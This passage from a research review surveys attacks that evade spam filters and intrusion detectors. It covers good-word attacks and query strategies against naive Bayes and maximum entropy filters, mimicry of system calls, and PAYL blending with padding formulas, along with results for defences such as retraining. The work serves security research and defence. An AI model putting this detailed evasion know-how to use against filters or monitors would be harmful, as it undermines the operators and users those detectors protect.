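where the sum covers the training messages that contain the word, the label is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and p is the filter's own probability that the message is spam. Their σ² was 0.1.

Suppose that a rare word occurs in ten ham messages and no spam, and that the filter gives each of those messages a 10% probability of being spam. The sum is −1, so the word's weight is −0.1. If a common word occurs in 3,000 ham messages and 1,000 spam messages, and the filter's probabilities for them add up to 1,010 instead of 1,000, the sum is −10 and the weight is −1. Naive Bayes ranks the two words in the opposite order. With equal amounts of spam and ham, and with 0.1 added to each count as Lowd and Meek did, the rare word has a weight of log(0.1/10.1), or −4.6, and the common one about −1.1.

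The Reuters list takes the most extreme ratios from the whole vocabulary of a news service, so it probably contains many rare words. The USENET list can contain only common words, whose ratios are seldom as extreme. Lowd and Meek found sharp clusters of naive Bayes weights that belonged to features seen only a few times, and only in spam or only in ham, which partly supports this explanation. News words may also tend to occur together, in newsletters for instance, so naive Bayes, unlike a maximum entropy filter, would overcount them. Without the lists, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

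### Finding good words by sending test messages

A spammer learns almost nothing from Graham-Cumming's active attack if the filter blocks every test message. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first looking for a message close to the filter's threshold.

The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and turns the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's classification changes. The last two versions differ by a single word, one barely legitimate and the other barely spam. The barely-spam message is so close to the threshold that adding one word can change its classification. If the message then passes, the added word is good. First-N, the simpler of the two attacks, tests dictionary words this way until it has the desired number of good words.

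Best-N looks for the heaviest good words. It also collects bad words by adding words to the barely legitimate message and noting which ones get it blocked. The attacker then adds each bad word to the barely spam message together with one good word at a time, and the message passes only if the good word outweighs the bad one. After enough comparisons with different bad words, the list contains mostly the heaviest good words in the dictionary. Either attack can fail if the starting pair of messages differs by a very heavy word, because few other words are then heavy enough to change the filter's decision. The attacker can usually start again from another pair.

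Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times on each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. These are the numbers of added words needed to free half the blocked spam, with the average number of test messages in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first few thousand test messages shorten the padding the most. Against the maximum entropy filter, about 4,300 messages reduce it from 149 words to 20, and some 65,000 more remove only another 11 words. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting ten million messages delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. They also suggested using public statistics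 to narrow the search before sending any queries, by running Best-N on only the words with the best and worst frequency ratios.

Graham-Cumming, reviewing the paper in 2006, again recommended cutting off the spammer's feedback. That works for a filter serving one person. But a spammer targeting a public mail service can open an account there and check its inbox, and a filter shared by all users will treat that account's mail like anyone else's.

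### Each active list stayed on its own filter

Lowd and Meek tested each active list only on the filter they had queried to build it. They did not try the nine words found with the maximum entropy filter on naive Bayes, or the 29 found with naive Bayes on maximum entropy. The paper therefore does not show that words chosen against one filter defeat another. Its abstract says that 30 words will get half of blocked spam past either filter, but those words may differ between the two filters, as with the passive lists.

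Lowd and Meek could easily have tested direct transfer, since they had both filters' weights and needed only to add up the weights one filter gave to the words on the other's list. The published figures suggest that the nine-word attack would probably have failed on naive Bayes, because even nine words as good as those on that filter's own Best-N list would supply only 9/29, or about a third, of what it requires. The figures are not enough to predict whether the 29 naive Bayes words would have worked on the maximum entropy filter. They would be more than enough if they were typical of the words First-N finds on that filter, since 20 of those suffice, but they would supply only about 4% of the requirement if they were more like the Reuters words.

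Lowd and Meek did not train a surrogate either. In *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, Burago and Lowd (2015) list three ways to find useful features when the filter's parameters are unknown: background knowledge, data similar to the filter's training data, and direct interaction with the filter. They cite the good-word paper for background knowledge and other researchers' work for similar data.

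### Heavy weights in the more accurate filter

The two filters are about equally vulnerable to the best passive lists, but the maximum entropy filter is much more vulnerable to active attacks. Even the quick First-N search against the maximum entropy filter gives a better list than the exhaustive Best-N search against naive Bayes, 20 words compared with 29.

The distribution of feature weights explains this. The average negative weight is almost the same in both filters, −0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes, but the most negative weight is −0.63 for maximum entropy and −0.13 for naive Bayes. A spammer would therefore need at least eight features to get the median blocked message past the naive Bayes filter, while two features with weights near −0.63 would be enough for the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who guesses from public text gets words of middling weight, for which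 the filters differ little, whereas one who can query the filter finds the few words with the most negative weights.

Training for accuracy encourages heavy weights on words that separate ham from spam in the training mail. These weights reduce errors only as long as spammers keep leaving those words out.

Lowd and Meek tried to limit the damage by reducing the prior's variance from 0.1 to 0.01, which pulls the weights harder towards zero. Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words. The Best-N attack needed about 14 to 18 words instead of nine, still fewer than against naive Bayes. They expected that an even smaller variance would make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail. *Nightmare at test time* also argues against putting too much weight on any single feature, and develops classifiers that hold up as well as possible when an adversary deletes the features whose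 loss does the most damage. It deals with deleted features rather than added words, but both attacks exploit heavy weights. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested on spam whether combining many linear classifiers, each trained on a random part of the messages or features, would spread the weight more evenly and make the filter harder to mislead.

### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only one that worked. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of the same words. A filter could also give wrong answers at random to mislead an attacker who is testing it, but the attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the errors also affect the provider's users.

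The defence that worked was to retrain the filter on padded spam. Lowd and Meek split the 10,000 test messages in half, and in one half they added words to each spam message until it passed the filter. The words came at random from a First-N or Best-N list of 1,000. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message as it was. They then added these 5,000 messages to the original 500,000, with extra copies so that they would count for more, and retrained. The other half of the test mail showed the effect. The table gives the percentage by which padding reduced the amount of spam blocked, compared with the original filter on unpadded spam:

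| Filter | First-N words | Best-N words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, original | 62.52% | 87.22% |
| Maximum entropy, original | 99.76% | 99.94% |
| Naive Bayes, retrained | −0.02% | −1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, retrained | −0.30% | 0.15% |

A negative figure means that the filter blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. Retraining also improved both filters on unpadded spam, by up to 1.4%. The top two rows give more direct evidence, because Lowd and Meek padded real messages for them instead of extrapolating from weights. When up to 100 words could be added, nearly all the spam that the maximum entropy filter had blocked got through.

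The bottom two rows overstate how well a working filter would do. Lowd and Meek chose the number of extra copies that gave the best results on the test data, which favours the defence. A more serious problem is that they tested the retrained filters on words from the same lists used in retraining, whereas a spammer with a test account would notice the drop in deliveries and search for new words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

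Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, repeated the test on 36,674 messages in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, the share of heavily padded test spam that logistic regression caught rose by about a third. When they added 30 or more, padding began to make spam easier to catch. They stress that this training works only if later spam contains the same good words as the training spam. They designed their own filter to avoid that dependence. It splits a message into parts and blocks the message if any part looks like spam.

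*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) simulated a spammer and a filter that both kept adapting. In each round, the spammer added the best available words, and then the filter was updated. The words soon stopped being good, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had vanished from spam, the next update made them good again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling. However, the naive Bayes model in each round learned only from that round's messages. Lowd and Meek kept all their old training mail, and a filter that also keeps its old padded spam should take longer to treat the dropped words as good again.

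### What an attacker has to know

Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer complete knowledge of the filter, including every weight. On Ling-Spam, the collection that Stern and colleagues had used, naive Bayes normally missed 94 of 481 spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the spammer added at most 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to counter this attack. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that an optimal spammer would have turned into that one, and adds their probabilities to the case for spam. This filter missed only 93 spam messages.

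In their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) object that real attackers rarely have the complete knowledge of the filter that Dalvi and colleagues assumed, and must learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. The objection also applies to the defence, since a filter designed to undo a perfect spammer's moves may do less well against an imperfect one who makes different moves. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that complete knowledge was unlikely in practice and had listed incomplete information as future work.

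*Adversarial Learning* asks how much an attacker can achieve by experiment alone. The attacker begins with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message xᵃ, which is the sales pitch exactly as the spammer would like to send it. Any change to the pitch has a cost:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, might have a higher cost than removing most other words. The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that passes the filter. Lowd and Meek call finding it the adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) problem. A type of filter is "ACRE k-learnable" if an attacker can always find a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the size of the descriptions of the filter and the starting messages.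 The attacker needs only one such message and does not have to reconstruct the whole filter to find it.

Both spam filters are linear classifiers, which score a message by a weighted sum of its features. For these classifiers, the answer depends on the type of feature. If the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The best plan is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. To find it, the attacker starts near the threshold and measures how far each feature has to move before the classification changes.

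Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent and the attacker cannot add more of it. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and such a combination can be very hard to find.

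An attacker can still get within a factor of two of the minimum number of changes when every change counts equally. The method starts from the message that passes and treats each difference from the ideal message as a change. It undoes any unnecessary change, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new one can replace, and stops when neither step works. The bound holds because, if a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would have to do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so the method would have found a replacement and continued.

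Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on the same Hotmail mail. With the 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack added, removed or disguised 23 words to get past naive Bayes and ten to get past maximum entropy. More than half the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 random dictionary words, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000 queries, while the number of changes rose only to 31 and 12. In 16.3% of runs on naive Bayes and 27.6% on maximum entropy, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body never produced the pair of messages it needed, one on each side of the threshold.

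All those queries help the attacker disguise only one message, whereas the words on a First-N or Best-N list can be added to any message. Both attacks assume that the filter stays the same. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after retraining, and what an attacker could learn by observation alone where test queries are impractical.

Later researchers also used the method to copy models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) applies the "Lowd-Meek attack" to linear models that return only a label, and recovers their weights with about 2,050 queries on average. The attacker can then use the copy to plan attacks on the target without querying it further. The method fails if the attacker cannot set the model's features directly, a limit Lowd and Meek had noted.

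In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker can find nearly the smallest change that evades a classifier without first learning the weights, and with fewer queries. The result applies to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. These classifiers include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept any input within a fixed distance of a normal profile.

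## Blending attacks fitted to an estimated traffic profile, 2002 to 2006

A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a test message, but an intruder whose probe sets off a detector may alert the people who run it. The intruder therefore has good reason to learn from another source what the detector treats as normal, and to send nothing until the attack is ready. Wang and Stolfo expected this to be difficult. Between 2002 and 2006, other researchers showed first that an attacker who knows a detector's profile can hide an attack by making it fit that profile, and then that a small sample of traffic can be enough to estimate the profile.

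### Mimicry attacks on system-call monitors

The first demonstrations targeted detectors that monitor programs on a single computer. A program makes a system call when it requests something from the operating system, such as opening a file or using the network. One family of detectors recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use, and later counted the sequences that were not in this record.

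In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) attacked pH, a member of this family with public source code. They assumed that the intruder had already taken control of a program without making any unusual calls. A mimicry attack is a sequence of calls that does the intended harm but contains only runs that the detector has on record. To find one, Wagner and Soto compared the set of sequences that the detector accepts with the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's purpose. Any sequence in both sets is a mimicry attack, and their program could check whether one existed in less than a second.

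Overlap is likely because nearly every system call has a harmless form. A program can ask for a file that does not exist, and pH records only that it made the call. Such filler serves the same purpose as good words in spam, except that its order matters. Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server, then searched for a version of a published attack on that server that pH would accept. The first search failed because three of the attack's calls would cause a mismatch in any sequence. After they replaced those steps with others that would do similar harm, the search found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were filler.

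They fitted this sequence to the target's own record, so the experiment involved no surrogate. But they argued that an attacker could manage without that record, because the behaviour of system software depends mostly on its version and configuration, so similar machines should have similar records. An attacker could collect records from several such machines and keep only the runs common to all of them. This list would omit some runs that the target allows, but the attacker needs only enough permitted runs to build one sequence.

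This is surrogate estimation in outline, and keeping only the common runs adds a safety margin. But Wagner and Soto say they did not test how well an attacker can predict the target's record, or whether differences between machines would be a serious barrier. They also did not run the finished attack against a protected machine. They checked the sequence on stide, a stricter detector related to pH, which found no mismatches. This did not test direct transfer either, because stide used the same record. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently showed that such detectors could be evaded in the same year, using a different method, and Wagner and Soto thought the two sets of results agreed.

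### Padding that left the attack code unchanged

Network attackers already disguised their code so that no fixed signature would match every copy of an attack. These polymorphic attacks change their bytes from copy to copy, usually by encrypting the code with a new key each time. The copies still do not look like normal traffic, because web requests consist mainly of printable characters and encrypted code contains many bytes that are not printable.

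CLET, a program published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 2003, went further by adding padding bytes to bring the byte frequencies of the whole packet closer to those of normal traffic. Its weakness, according to Fogla, Sharif and colleagues in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), is that only the padding follows the normal frequencies. The encrypted code keeps whatever bytes the encryption produces, and their frequencies may be far from normal.

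The Georgia Institute of Technology group behind that paper had sketched an alternative two years earlier. *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* (2004), a technical report by Kolesnikov and Lee that later papers also credit to Dagon, considered worms that disguise themselves by imitating normal traffic. It assumed that the worm had already entered one system and was spreading too slowly for a rise in traffic to reveal it. Fogla and colleagues describe the report as a preliminary exploration. Their own paper turned the idea into a procedure with a measurable result, using PAYL as the target.

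### How PAYL scores a packet

PAYL stores two numbers for each of the 256 byte values, the average frequency mᵢ of byte i in normal packets of a given length and the standard deviation sᵢ of that frequency from packet to packet. If byte i has frequency xᵢ in a new packet, the packet's anomaly score is

score = Σᵢ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (sᵢ + α)

Wang and Stolfo derived this from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a distribution. They treated the bytes as independent and dropped the squares and square roots to make the detector faster. The constant α, which they set to 0.001, prevents division by zero when a byte never occurred in training. A packet in which every byte value lay one standard deviation from its average would score about 256, which they used as the threshold in one test.

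If a byte makes up 5% of a normal packet on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 8% of a new packet, it adds 0.03/0.011, or about 2.7, to the score. A byte that never occurred in training has an average and standard deviation of zero, so if it makes up just 1% of a packet, it adds 0.01/0.001, or 10. Unfamiliar bytes therefore raise the score far more than familiar ones, and encrypted code contains many of them.

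Fogla and colleagues print the formula without the absolute value. As printed, it would let a shortage of one byte cancel an excess of another. Each set of frequencies adds up to 1, so if all the standard deviations were equal, every packet would score zero. The omission is almost certainly a misprint. Fogla's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, includes the same experiment and repeats the omission, but its general definition of the distance for detectors of this type has the absolute value.

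### An artificial profile

Fogla and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to break into a host Y on a network that PAYL guards. The attacker already controls a host X, which is on another network and regularly communicates with Y. The attacker knows that the target is PAYL and how PAYL learns, but cannot see its profile, training traffic or threshold. The attacker can see ordinary traffic from X to Y, however, and runs PAYL's learning procedure on it to produce what Fogla and colleagues call an artificial profile. If recording traffic is too hard, the attacker can generate ordinary requests to the same service and learn from those.

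The artificial profile is a surrogate for the target's own profile. The attack is passive because the attacker builds the surrogate from normal traffic alone, whereas Graham-Cumming's evil filter learnt from the target's decisions. The attacker still has to guess the target's threshold, and can base the guess on how many false alarms an operator is likely to tolerate.

Fogla and colleagues note that, in theory, one normal packet would be enough. If the attack reproduces that packet's byte frequencies exactly, PAYL gives both the same score, so the attack passes whenever the normal packet does. The surrogate therefore does not have to match the target closely, as long as it leads the attacker to byte frequencies that the target accepts.

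Using several packets is safer, and the form of PAYL's score helps explain why even a few make a large difference. The score, which is lower for more normal traffic, adds up weighted distances, so the score of an average is never higher than the average of the scores. A profile averaged over ten normal packets therefore scores no higher than those packets do on average, and it usually scores lower because their individual oddities partly cancel. An operator has to set the threshold high enough to let most single packets through, so an attack that resembles the average of a handful of them can get through too.

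### How much padding a match needs

The attacker fits the attack to the artificial profile in two steps. The attacker first replaces each byte value in the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, using a table that makes the change reversible. CLET did not include this substitution. The attacker then adds padding until the byte frequencies match the profile. Fogla and colleagues worked out how much padding this takes.

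Let L be the length of the encoded text after the replacement, and let N be the final length with padding. Let f(x) be the frequency of byte x in the artificial profile and g(x) its frequency in the encoded text. A packet that matches the profile exactly must contain N · f(x) copies of x. The encoded text already supplies L · g(x) of them, so the padding has to supply the rest:

padding(x) = N · f(x) − L · g(x)

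This number cannot be negative, because the attacker can add bytes but cannot take any out of the encoded text. N must therefore be at least L · g(x) / f(x) for every byte, and the most overused byte sets the limit:

N = δ · L, where δ is the largest value of g(x) / f(x)

At this length, the most overused byte needs no padding, and every other byte x needs L · (δ · f(x) − g(x)) added copies. No shorter packet can match the profile exactly, because the most overused byte would still be too frequent.

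The paper includes a toy case with three normal symbols, a, b and c, whose frequencies are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The attack text has eight symbols, four of one kind and four of another. The attacker replaces the first kind with b, and the second with a half the time and c the other half. The encoded text then contains two a's, four b's and two c's:

| Symbol | Normal frequency | Encoded frequency | Ratio | Copies in encoded text | Padding | Final copies |
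|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The largest ratio is 1.25, so eight symbols become ten. The attack would have been longer if the attacker had used only a for the second kind of symbol. Then a would have made up half the encoded text, δ would have been 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and the match would have needed more than 13 symbols.

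The formula also shows that an exact match is impossible if the encoded text contains even one copy of a byte that never occurs in the profile, because f(x) = 0 for that byte and no amount of padding can compensate. The attack code used by Fogla and colleagues contained 109 different byte values, but the traffic available to the attacker contained only 86 to 89 at each packet length. They replaced the rarest leftover values with bytes that do not occur in normal traffic, and accepted the higher score. They also fixed the length of each packet in advance, which limited the space for padding. For both reasons, the experiment tested approximate matches.

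### Fourteen days for the detector and one for the attacker

Fogla and colleagues recorded about 15 days of web traffic coming into their department in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, which contained 4,356,565 packets, and gave the attacker the last day's traffic. (Fogla's thesis gives the period as about seven days in one place and mentions 14 in another.) As a check, they repeated the test with a randomly chosen day for the attacker, but they give no separate figures for it. They tested the original PAYL, which counts single bytes, and a version that counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

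The total of over four million packets says little about how well PAYL had learnt, because it keeps a separate profile for each packet length. The experiment used three lengths:

| | 418 bytes | 730 bytes | 1,460 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets for the detector | 16,490 | 540 | 1,781 |
| Packets in the attacker's day | 2,168 | 82 | 249 |
| Packets the attacker used, single bytes | 8 | 8 | 14 |
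| Packets the attacker used, byte pairs | 20 | 18 | 40 |

The attacker needed very little traffic. If packets arrived evenly at the rates in the table, the attacker would have collected 20 packets of 418 bytes in about 15 minutes and 18 packets of 730 bytes in a little over five hours. Wang and Stolfo had assumed that an attacker would have to record traffic for a long time.

The numbers in the last two rows come from a stopping rule borrowed from PAYL. After every two packets, the attacker added up the absolute differences in frequency between the new artificial profile and the previous one, and stopped if the total was below 0.05. This tests whether the profile has settled, not whether it is accurate. Each new pair of packets has less influence on a running average than the pair before, so the rule becomes easier to satisfy as the sample grows. By the 40th packet, the last two can differ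 from the profile by a total of up to 1, out of a maximum of 2, and the attacker will still stop.

Fogla and colleagues provided better evidence by scoring the artificial profile against PAYL's real profile, as if it were a packet. With samples of up to 50 packets, the scores ranged from about 10 to 45 for single bytes and from about 100 to 400 for pairs, and they fell as the sample grew. Even with a threshold strict enough to flag one normal packet in ten, single-byte PAYL accepts scores up to 61 at the least favourable packet length, so an attack that matched the artificial profile exactly would have passed.

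### The same packets on the artificial and the real profile

Fogla and colleagues then divided their attack into between 1 and 12 packets, used the artificial profile to blend each packet, and scored the packets on both profiles. They counted an attack as successful only if all its packets passed, so an attack's score is that of its most anomalous packet. The blended packets scored higher, meaning more anomalous, on the target's real profile than on the artificial profile used as its surrogate.

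The toy case shows that this loss arises because the attacker copies the sample's errors along with the profile. Suppose the real frequencies of a, b and c are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.32, but the attacker's small sample gave 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The ten-symbol text scores zero on the artificial profile. If each sᵢ + α on the real profile is 0.05, the text scores 0.02/0.05 + 0 + 0.02/0.05, or 0.8, on the target.

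Because the text matches the artificial profile exactly, that profile would also score 0.8 on the real one. An attack that matched the artificial profile imperfectly would score higher on the real profile than on the artificial one by at most the artificial profile's own score, provided each profile gave each byte the same weight as the other did. In practice this limit on the loss is only approximate, because the attacker also has to estimate the standard deviations from a few packets, but it still gives a sense of scale. A loss of 45 would use up most of a threshold of 61, but only about a quarter of 167, the threshold PAYL needs at the same length to keep false alarms down to one in 10,000.

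Choosing better replacements would hardly have reduced these scores. In the thesis, Fogla computed encodings for single-byte PAYL that were within 0.2% of the best possible, and their scores were almost identical to those from the simple method. The remaining scores were due to sampling error in the surrogate and the limited space for padding.

The comparison with CLET shows that traffic data alone did not make the difference. Fogla and colleagues gave CLET the same day of traffic and measured the lowest score that any of its attacks achieved:

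| Lowest score of a CLET attack | 418 bytes | 730 bytes | 1,460 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 872 | 652 | 355 |
| Byte pairs | 1,399 | 1,313 | 977 |

All of these scores exceed the threshold at which PAYL raises a false alarm on one normal packet in 10,000, so PAYL could catch all the CLET attacks with very few false alarms. The blended attacks scored well below the CLET attacks at every length and for every number of packets, and the paper claims on this basis that blending works in all these cases. But scoring below the CLET attacks is an easy standard to meet, because an operator could set the threshold much lower.

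### Evasion at stricter thresholds

The more demanding test starts from the false alarms that an operator will accept. Fogla and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal packets would exceed it, and then counted how many packets the attacker had to spread the attack over. They tried one replacement table for the whole attack and a separate table for each packet. The table below gives each threshold, with the smaller of the two packet counts in brackets:

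| False alarms | 418, single | 418, pairs | 730, single | 730, pairs | 1,460, single | 1,460, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 (17) | 373 (12) | 64 (5) | 468 (5) | 75 (3) | 448 (2) |
| 1% | 79 (12) | 457 (8) | 144 (2) | 626 (3) | 82 (3) | 531 (2) |
| 0.1% | 126 (5) | 562 (6) | 165 (2) | 671 (3) | 239 (1) | 932 (1) |
| 0.01% | 167 (5) | 583 (5) | 245 (2) | 805 (2) | 243 (1) | 935 (1) |

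Stricter thresholds force the attacker to spread the attack code over more packets, so that each has more room for padding. Five packets of 730 bytes each got past either version of PAYL, even at the 10% setting. The attack code was 558 bytes long, so each packet carried about 112 bytes of it, or 15% of the packet. The five packets totaled 3,650 bytes, but this particular attack had to send about 10 kilobytes to work at all, so the extra length was no disadvantage.

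The 10% setting would produce about 31,000 false alarms a day on this network, which carried some 311,000 packets daily, so no operator could work with it. Because the attack evaded PAYL even at that setting, tightening the threshold is not a practical defence for this detector. However, the 730-byte result rests on the profile with the least training data of the three, 540 packets. At 418 bytes, where PAYL had trained on 16,490 packets, the attacker needed 17 packets for single bytes. For two of the four combinations of PAYL version and replacement method at that length, the paper gives no number, presumably because no number of packets tried was enough. The shorter packets also had less room for padding, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better training from that of packet length.

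The packet counts also somewhat understate how many packets a real attacker would need. Fogla and colleagues found the smallest number that worked by scoring packets on the target's real profile, which an attacker cannot see. A real attacker would have to choose the number beforehand and allow for the loss between surrogate and target. The counts are not very precise either. Fogla's thesis reports that eight packets of 418 bytes are enough for single-byte PAYL at the 1% setting, while the 2006 paper reports 12, even though the simple and near-optimal encodings scored almost the same.

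### Why byte pairs helped so little

Counting byte pairs should make blending harder, since an attacker has to reproduce some of the order of the bytes as well as their frequencies. Fogla and colleagues proved that it does, in one sense. They showed that deciding whether a one-to-one replacement of the attack's bytes can produce only normal pairs is NP-complete. Each byte value can be drawn as a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever that pair occurs in traffic. The replacement then has to fit the attack's network of points and arrows inside the network for normal traffic.

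The hardness result, like Lowd and Meek's on words, applies to the exact problem, and the attacker needs only an approximate answer. Fogla and colleagues matched the most frequent pairs in the attack to the most frequent pairs in normal traffic, one after another, and accepted a few abnormal pairs. Their attacks got higher anomaly scores on the pair version than on the single-byte version at every length, but the pair version needed much higher thresholds to avoid false alarms. They concluded that the pair version was only marginally better at detecting attacks and used far more memory.

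The thresholds are probably high because a short packet can contain only a small share of the pairs in the profile. A 418-byte packet contains 417 pairs, but PAYL had recorded 4,325 different ones at that length, so any normal packet lacks most of them, and the ones it contains vary from packet to packet. A threshold high enough to allow for this variation also lets a blended attack through. The attacker's whole day of traffic contained only 2,847 different pairs, about two thirds as many as PAYL had recorded, and the artificial profile came from just 20 of that day's packets. Wagner and Soto had already argued, for system calls, that an incomplete list of what is normal can be enough for an attacker.

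### How much the surrogate shared with the target

The experiment gave the attacker a closer surrogate than the attacker would have in the scenario. In the scenario, the attacker watches traffic from one host, X, to another, Y. In the test, the attacker received a full day of the web traffic entering the whole department, recorded from the same stream as PAYL's training data and immediately after it. One host's requests might vary much less than the whole department's. An attacker at X could still succeed by imitating that host's requests closely, since PAYL presumably accepts most of them, but Fogla and colleagues did not measure this.

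The 2006 experiment also did not use a surrogate trained at one site to attack PAYL at another. Wang and Stolfo suspected that every site's traffic was consistently different, and planned to test this by comparing several sites. The 2006 experiment did not test that suspicion, because both profiles came from one site. It refuted only the further claim that an attacker with access to a site's traffic would need a long time to learn its profile.

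Traffic to even one site can change within weeks. Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on two days of August traffic to their department's web server and tested it on a day in September. It flagged 1.3% of the packets, compared with 0.092% when they both trained and tested it on the September traffic. They attributed much of the increase to PDF files, which student applicants had begun to upload. A profile that an attacker estimated in August might therefore have differed from that of a detector trained in September, although an attack that imitated August's ordinary requests could still have passed if such requests remained common. Fogla and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using traffic from adjacent days in one month.

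The surrogate and the target also used the same learning algorithm and features, and all the packets carried the same attack. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker who knows everything about PAYL except its training data can reconstruct enough of the profile from similar data to evade it. Fogla and colleagues did not test packets fitted to PAYL on a different detector, so the experiment provides no evidence about direct transfer. They also did not test the newer version of PAYL that Wang, Cretu and Stolfo presented in *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* (2005), which keeps several profiles for each packet length. They believed their attack would still work if the attacker used the new learning algorithm and collected more traffic.

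They also predicted that it "may be fairly easy" to devise other blending methods for other detectors that rely only on packet statistics, because simple statistics describe normal traffic too loosely to exclude a deliberate imitation. They expected detectors that analyse the structure of requests or look for executable code to do better, though these would need more computing time. They also proposed randomising the features or combining several models, but tested neither defence against the attack. The prediction concerns new attacks, each fitted to its own target, so even if correct it would not mean that packets made for PAYL can evade other detectors. In the thesis a year later, Fogla wrote that the methods used against PAYL relied on heuristics that would not necessarily work for other anomaly detectors.

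## One attack tested on several spam filters, 2005 to 2008

Unlike the packets made for PAYL, Wittel and Wu's padded spam was tested on two filters, one of which caught all of it. Three groups ran larger tests of this kind between 2005 and 2008. Two of them altered their spam without consulting any filter, so their results show how widely filters shared a weakness. The third, at the Technical University of Vienna, chose its changes using its own filter's word scores, then also tried the altered messages on filters made by outside companies and developers. This came closer to testing direct transfer than the work of Wittel and Wu or Lowd and Meek.

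### Camouflaged spam on four filters

In *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, Webb, Chitti and Pu (2005) used about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones, roughly a hundred times as much mail as other researchers were using. The mail came from many sources, so the filters were more like a large provider's than one person's. The four filters were naive Bayes, a support vector machine, LogitBoost and SpamProbe. In its simplest form, a support vector machine is another weighted sum of features, with the boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training messages on either side. LogitBoost combines many simple rules into one score, and SpamProbe is a ready-made statistical filter.

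Webb and colleagues camouflaged each spam message by joining it to portions of legitimate mail. Some messages contained twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others contained twice as much legitimate text as spam. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, each filter reached up to 98% accuracy on ordinary mail, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% on camouflaged messages.

How bad a score of 50% is depends on the test mail. A filter that scored 50% on camouflaged spam alone would still catch half of it. If half the test messages were ham, a filter could score 50% by letting everything through. The summary by Jorgensen and colleagues is consistent with either test set.

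All four filters lost accuracy, whereas CRM114 had withstood Wittel and Wu's random words. The difference may be due to the padding, because a passage from a real message keeps its word order and so also contains the word combinations that CRM114 counts. This is a guess, since Webb and colleagues did not test CRM114.

The experiment by Webb and colleagues shows a weakness common to four learning methods. It does not show an attack transferring from one filter to another, because the camouflage came from legitimate mail and was made without using any of the filters. The researchers then retrained all four filters on a mixture of normal and camouflaged messages, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam, and all four identified the camouflaged messages more accurately.

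The same group drew a broader lesson in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques* (Pu, Webb and colleagues, 2006). Spammers can hide or outweigh telltale words, but most spam has to contain a working link, because the spammer earns nothing unless readers can reach the site. The group proposed judging messages by their links as well as their words, but published no results for the idea. The Vienna experiment provided some results the next year.

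### How stable the vocabulary of spam was

In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007) replaced spammy words with less spammy synonyms instead of adding words. This avoided the blocks of added words that had become a sign of spam and that some programs could detect.

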